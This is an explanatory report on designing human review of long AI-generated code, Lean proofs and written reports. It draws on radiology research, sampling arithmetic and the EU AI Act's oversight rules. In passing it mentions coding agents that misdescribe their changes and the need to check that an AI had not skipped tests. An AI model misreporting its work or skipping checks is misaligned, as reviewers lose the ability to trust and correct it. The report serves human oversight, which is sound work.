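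The mammogram experiment by Evans and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often readers miss the same cancers. Radiologists reading alone missed 15 of the cancers during normal work, and in the later test session all six readers found the same seven of those. If the 15 had been no harder to find than the rest, and the six readers had missed cancers independently at their average rate of 12%, the chance of all six finding a given cancer would have been 0.88⁶, or 46%, which also gives about seven of the 15.

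This suggests that many of the hospital misses were lapses that a second reader could have caught, rather than cancers that were especially hard to see. The evidence is limited because it comes from only 15 cancers and cancer was common in the test session. In a hospital, both readers would expect cancer to be rare, which could make them more likely to miss the same cancers. The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening can't show how much a second radiologist added, because its standard procedure already used two.

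A second reviewer roughly doubles the reading time and can add false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 2% of sound functions, independently of each other, at least one of them will flag about 4%. Requiring both to flag a function would nearly eliminate false alarms, but if their misses are independent, it would also cut the share of errors found from 60% to 36%. A team could instead ask a third person to settle disagreements. A fair test would compare any of these arrangements with one reviewer who spends the same total time.

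Reviewers can also share information about where they looked. Litchfield, Ball and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Viewing another person's eye movements improves identification of pulmonary nodules*. They found that seeing where someone else had looked helped radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them, identify lung nodules. But a second reader who follows the first one's gaze may skip the same places. Reviewers who want the full benefit of two independent reviews should therefore share this information only after both have finished.

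### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Planted errors are meant to counter the prevalence effect by making errors seem less rare. Airports use a version called threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapon. Screeners see threats more often than they would in real luggage, and they get feedback the job usually lacks.

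Laboratory results suggest that planted targets make people more willing to report something, but not better at telling targets from other items. Peltier and Becker describe seven experiments that Jeremy Wolfe's group published in 2007, only one of which increased the number of rare targets people found. In that experiment, the researchers mixed long periods of rare targets, without feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each search whether they had been right. People also made more false alarms as a result.

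The group also tried penalising people for answering too quickly, with a "speeding ticket". People took longer to say that a target was absent but were no more accurate. Peltier and Becker suggest that they had already stopped searching and were waiting to answer. A minimum review time for code could fail for the same reason, though this experiment tested simpler searches.

Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how much work it takes to check them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions contain a bug, and planted errors lead a reviewer to lower their threshold for flagging code. As in the earlier signal detection example, the reviewer now flags 70% of faulty functions instead of 40%, and 10% of sound functions instead of 2%.

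| | Real bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before planting errors | 4 | 20 |
| After planting errors | 7 | 99 |

The reviewer finds three more bugs but also raises 79 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra bug. This could be worthwhile if a quick test can show whether each alarm is real, but it wouldn't be if each took an hour of an expert's time.

A team can also use planted errors to measure how well a review is working. If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 60%. If they also find nine real errors, the program probably contained about 15 real errors (9 / 0.6), so about six remain. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors were 20 obvious typing mistakes, the detection rate would greatly overstate how well the review caught missing security checks. The team must also keep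 a record of every planted error and remove it before anyone uses the program.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Misses it targets | Main evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling places of long dwell | Decision errors | 16% gain among six trainees; no gain among experts in a later experiment | Moderate for trainees reading X-rays |
| Showing unsearched areas | Search errors | Ten experiments: two gains, two losses and six with no effect | Fairly strong evidence that simple versions don't help |
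| Showing expert gaze | Search errors | 40 novices followed a path closer to the experts' | Weak for finding bugs |
| Listing possible findings | Inattentional blindness | Missed tumours fell from 66% to 3% | Large effect, but from one scan and separate groups |
| Code review checklists | Search errors and missed comparisons | Mixed results among 67 developers | Weak |
| Self-explanation training | Missed comparisons | Better understanding of proofs in laboratory and classroom | Good for understanding; untested for finding errors |
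| Split or unified view | Missed comparisons | No significant difference among 12 people | Too weak to choose between them |
| Showing what a change affects | Missed comparisons | 11 people worked faster and found more bugs | Weak |
| Second reviewer | Any miss the first reviewer doesn't share | Overlap of misses in one mammogram experiment | Sound arithmetic; the real gain depends on independence |
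| Planted errors with feedback | Early stopping and a high decision threshold | More hits and more false alarms in laboratory searches | Moderate in the laboratory; untested for code |

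## Designing human review of long AI-generated code, proofs and reports

Participants in the code-review experiments mostly read between a dozen and a few hundred lines. In 2026, GitHub rewrote the program that runs its AI coding agent, Copilot, as more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the work took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, led most of the work with a team's support and estimated that he spent about three weeks on it himself.

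InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, with an average length of about 6,250 lines. At the pace developers chose in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, one person would need 14 to 20 hours to read a pull request of that length. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all the new code, as Jovanović notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026).

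OpenAI reports that three engineers built a program of about a million lines in five months by directing its coding agent, Codex. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The program grew by about 2,300 lines per engineer per day, which would take 5 to 7.5 hours to read at the same pace. Review software is adapting to such volumes. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) explains how GitHub rebuilt a review screen to open a pull request of a million lines.

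No experiment described here tested a whole review procedure on output this long. Anyone designing such a procedure has to combine steps that researchers tested separately on short material with steps that seem sensible but are untested.

### How teams review AI-written code

Studies of public projects disagree about how often people review what AI agents write. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for pull requests by people. Duma and colleagues probably used pull requests from 2025, so practice may have changed since. The studies may also differ in whether they count reviews by bots.

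A record of review doesn't show that a person read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing, and people often steered the agent instead of checking its code independently. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That suggests people don't just approve AI-generated code without checking it. Agents' pull requests are merged sooner, but they also tend to be smaller.

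Leading open-source AI projects now have more code but fewer human review comments per line, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Fewer comments could mean cleaner code or less careful reading. Eye tracking could help distinguish the two, but none of these studies used it.

### A review plan for code

Suppose an AI system writes 20,000 lines of code for an online shop, and the team has 40 hours to review them. About 2,000 of the lines handle payments, logins and customer records.

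| Step | Hours | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the requirements, including what must not change | 2 | Omissions and narrow instructions | Inferred; weak correlation among 11 reviewers |
| Run tests and analysis tools, and check what they cover | 2 | Errors that look like correct code | Inferred |
| Have the AI deliver units of about 200 lines, each with one purpose | – | Unread material and tiredness | Inferred |
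| Two people separately read the 2,000 riskiest lines before anything else | 20 | Weaker review of later files; one person's lapses | Order tested on short files, with mixed results; second reader inferred |
| Check how the units connect | 4 | Errors that show only in a comparison | Weak test with 11 people |
| Read a random sample of the other units | 10 | Skipping code that looks routine | Inferred |
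| Read an AI reviewer's comments | 2 | Searching only where the AI points | AI comments tested; showing them last untested |

The plan allows an hour for 200 lines. That is about half the pace in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, where participants missed each defect about half the time. Nobody has shown that 200 lines an hour would be slow enough.

Automated tests are most useful when someone other than the AI has decided what the correct result is. If an AI writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. Sumner, whose team used Claude to rewrite the program Bun, already had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one platform, the suite made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner also confirmed that the tests were running and that the AI had not skipped any.

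The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, one line added a file to a list as part of a check. The old language runs such a check in every version of the program, but Rust leaves the equivalent check out of the version that users get, so that version no longer added the file. The developers' own version still worked, so testing it alone could not have revealed the fault, and a person comparing the two lines would have seen nearly identical text.

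Another regression was easier to see. The AI had set a size to 64 where the original used 2,048, and a comment beside the number marked it as a stand-in. Large projects then hit the lower limit. A reviewer could find leftovers like this by searching for words such as "stand-in" and "placeholder", without reading the whole program.

People can also review the instructions before the AI applies them everywhere. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read over the resulting guide, and had Claude convert three files before it started on all 1,448. A mistake in the guide could have spread to hundreds of files, so reading it carefully was probably more useful than spending the same time on finished code. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, but describes the project's failures in detail.

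To check a program against a specification, a reviewer needs a description of what the program should do that doesn't come from the AI's summary of its own work. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites evidence that agents sometimes misdescribe their changes. In a rewrite, the old program can serve as the specification, though Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss behaviour hidden in the old code.

GitHub's team submitted one component per pull request and published 135 releases along the way. Reviewers can finish a small unit in one sitting, but they may miss mismatches between units. Dividing 20,000 lines into 100 units creates 4,950 pairs, and a bug may lie in how any pair fits together. The plan therefore sets aside four hours for checking connections between units, using a tool that lists what each change affects.

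Deciding which files are risky takes judgement. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines whether a pull request's size and file types can predict how much review it will need. Such a forecast could help a team plan its time, but the files that need a lot of discussion aren't always the ones where a bug would do the most harm. For example, a bug in a three-line change to a login check may do more harm than one in a thousand lines of page layout.

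Testing first removes the errors that machines find easily, so reviewers see fewer errors and may miss a larger share of those that remain. A screen showing that every test passed could also reassure reviewers, as low AI scores seemed to reassure radiologists. Both effects are inferences. A team could tell reviewers exactly what the tests do not cover and ask them to look there.

### What a proof checker settles

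Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it reduces the need to check proofs repeatedly by hand. Each step must have a valid reason, so Lean checks the connections that expert readers check by moving their eyes back and forth between lines. Lean would reject the flawed student proof about multiples of 3 at its second line.

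Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one its readers have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, uses a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The faulty version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

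Lean accepts that statement as meaningful but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Suppose someone adds a condition that no number can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and less than 3. Lean would accept a very short proof, but it wouldn't prove any case of Fermat's theorem. A mathematician who knows the theorem well might miss the added condition and see the version they expect, as proofreaders do with predictable words.

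In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community certified it as correct and explained why in Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The community used Buzzard's four tests:

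1. The statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

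KIberblick points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit the argument, because the statement predated the proof. Sutherland records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that one independent checking program verified the full exported proof in under 28 minutes. At that point, according to KIberblick, nobody had yet understood the proof. People still have to find and explain its ideas.

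People have less to read when experts have already checked more of the statement. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI-generated Lean version draws on more than 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups. At the pace of the code-review experiment, reading 5,600 lines would take 13 to 18 hours. Difficult mathematics would probably take longer, but a small team could do it.

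### A review plan for proofs

A paper's Lean code may not cover its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and about 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI had not promised that the code would cover every main result. According to Buzzard's post, for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary.

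OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

A reviewer with an AI-written manuscript could work in this order:

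1. Ask for a Lean version of the main theorem and run it through independent checkers. The Riemann proof is a successful example of this step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, argues that AI has now made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean, so the request is reasonable.
2. Write down the theorem from the paper, then compare it with the Lean statement and try extreme cases such as zero. This step is an inference from the research on expectation, though the 38 mismatches show why someone has to make the comparison.
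3. Read every definition that does not come from a library experts have already checked. This follows from how Lean works, but the eye-tracking experiments did not test how many wrong definitions people catch.
4. In parts without Lean code, start with the results that others depend on, and explain why each line follows. The research on self-explanation suggests this step, but its value for catching errors is an inference.
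5. Ask a second mathematician to review the same informal parts, after agreeing how much detail the author may leave out. The split verdicts on short proofs suggest this step, which is also untested.

Large proofs can be difficult even to run. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory and he needed one with 96 processor cores. He ran the code in isolation because unknown AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

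Formalising mathematics quickly is also risky. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. If a shared library contains a wrong definition, every theorem that relies on it can pass the checker and still mean something other than its readers think.

### A review plan for reports

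No checker can certify a written report in this way, so people have to do more of the checking. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggests that invented references may have disappeared. If so, confirming that a source exists will catch fewer errors, and reviewers will have to check whether the source supports the claim.

Suppose an AI-written report contains 220 factual claims, and 20 of them would change the reader's decision if they were false. The reviewer traces all 20 to their sources. For each claim, the reviewer notes what the source states before looking back at the report's sentence, to keep the report from influencing how they read the source. That precaution is an inference from the proofreading research. Tracing claims has some direct support from the experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which people who could check claims against a short text on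 screen were not misled by wrong AI advice.

The reviewer then recalculates the key figures from the original data. If the report gives the wrong number of patients in a trial, the percentages based on it may also be wrong. In a separate step, the reviewer compares each conclusion with the results, because most of the reviewers studied by Baxt and colleagues overlooked an unsupported conclusion. Baxt and colleagues did not test whether a separate step would have helped, so this recommendation is an inference.

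For the remaining 200 claims, the reviewer checks a random sample. Suppose k of N claims are false and the reviewer checks n of them. If the reviewer recognises every false claim in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims from N. With 200 claims, 10 of them false and 40 checked, P is 90%.

Real reviewers miss some of the false claims they check. If h is the share they catch, each false claim has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance of h of being caught there, or hn/N overall. A good approximation is therefore

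P ≈ 1 − (1 − hn/N)ᵏ

The table applies it to a sample of 40 from 200 claims.

| False claims among the 200 | Reviewer catches all in the sample | Catches 60% | Catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 92% | 71% |
| 10 | 89% | 72% | 46% |
| 4 | 59% | 40% | 22% |
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 6% |

The last column is close to the rate at which physicians caught errors in AI-drafted patient messages. The hit rate has to go inside the formula because a reviewer who misses one false claim in the sample may catch another. Multiplying the final 89% by 60% instead would give 53%, which is too low.

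Checking a sample of claims works well for finding out whether a report is generally unreliable, but it is likely to miss a single false claim. If four of a report's 200 claims are false, a reviewer who catches 60% of the false claims they check would have to check about 176 claims to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Reviewers therefore can't rely on sampling to check the claims that matter most.

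A clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems, because this reviewer would still find no errors in about one sample in 20 if 23 of the 200 claims were false. Two false claims in the sample suggest about 17 in all (2 / 0.12), so the reviewer should send the report back or check the rest, not just correct those two.

The sample of claims has to be random, because reviewers who pick the ones that look doubtful will miss false claims that fit smoothly into their sentences. If the AI wrote the sections from different sources, errors may cluster in one section, so it makes sense to draw some claims from each.

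### What the law assumes about human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. The article also requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must also verify a match separately, with some exceptions.

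Bodkin and colleagues object that Article 14 leaves unclear how much the overseer has to understand. The experiments also give little support for the article's assumption that awareness helps. Wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI, although their trial had no untrained group. Most developers who reviewed files in different orders thought the order had not affected them, and people can't correct for a lapse in attention that they don't notice.

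Human oversight also takes time, and the Act seems better suited to decisions about single cases than to very long output. An official can examine one recommendation about a job applicant much as a radiologist examines one mammogram, but someone reviewing an 800,000-line program has to find a faulty line before overriding it. An AI system isn't high-risk simply because it writes code, so Article 14 doesn't generally require companies to have people read what coding agents produce.

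An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Organisations could use the delay to plant known errors and measure how many their overseers catch. The share caught would be better evidence of effective oversight than a signed statement that all overseers understand automation bias.

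### Whether people should still read every line

The main argument against reading every line is that careful reading takes too long and fast reading misses too much. In the shop example, one person would have to read 500 lines an hour to cover all 20,000 lines in the 40 hours. That is faster than the pace at which developers missed about half of the planted defects. Approving the code after such a fast reading could also give the team false confidence.

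Concentrating on the riskiest code is better only if the team can identify it. Suppose the fast reader catches 40% of the serious bugs. Under the plan, two people each catch 60% of the serious bugs in the risky 2,000 lines, or 84% together if their misses are independent. The ten hours of sampling cover only 2,000 of the remaining 18,000 lines, so they catch about 7% of the serious bugs there.

| Share of serious bugs in the risky files | Caught by the plan | Caught by reading everything quickly |
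|---|---|---|
| 70% | 61% | 40% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% |

These detection rates are invented. At these rates, the plan does better if the files the team ranked as risky contain at least 43% of the serious bugs. A team could check its ranking by recording where serious bugs turn up later. The table leaves out the bugs that the tests and the AI reviewer catch.

The best argument for reading everything is that automated checks cover only what someone thought to specify. If nobody wrote a test for a security check, the program can pass every test even if an AI removes that check. Someone reading the code might notice the removal, but they might also miss it, just as most radiologists looking for lung nodules in one study missed a very large breast tumour.

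Reading the work also keeps people able to repair and direct it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which using AI impaired developers' understanding of a new programming library and their ability to read and debug code. A team that stops reading code may find it harder to start again when something breaks.

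Bodkin and colleagues propose preserving that understanding without requiring people to read every line. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors choose an important piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without AI help. They must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, but don't have to explain everything that happens inside an AI model. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they can explain it.

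People might be more careful if they knew they could be audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An audit would also test understanding directly, which gaze recordings can't do. But a team could explain its program's design perfectly and still have missed a small error in the code, such as a `<` that should be `<=`.
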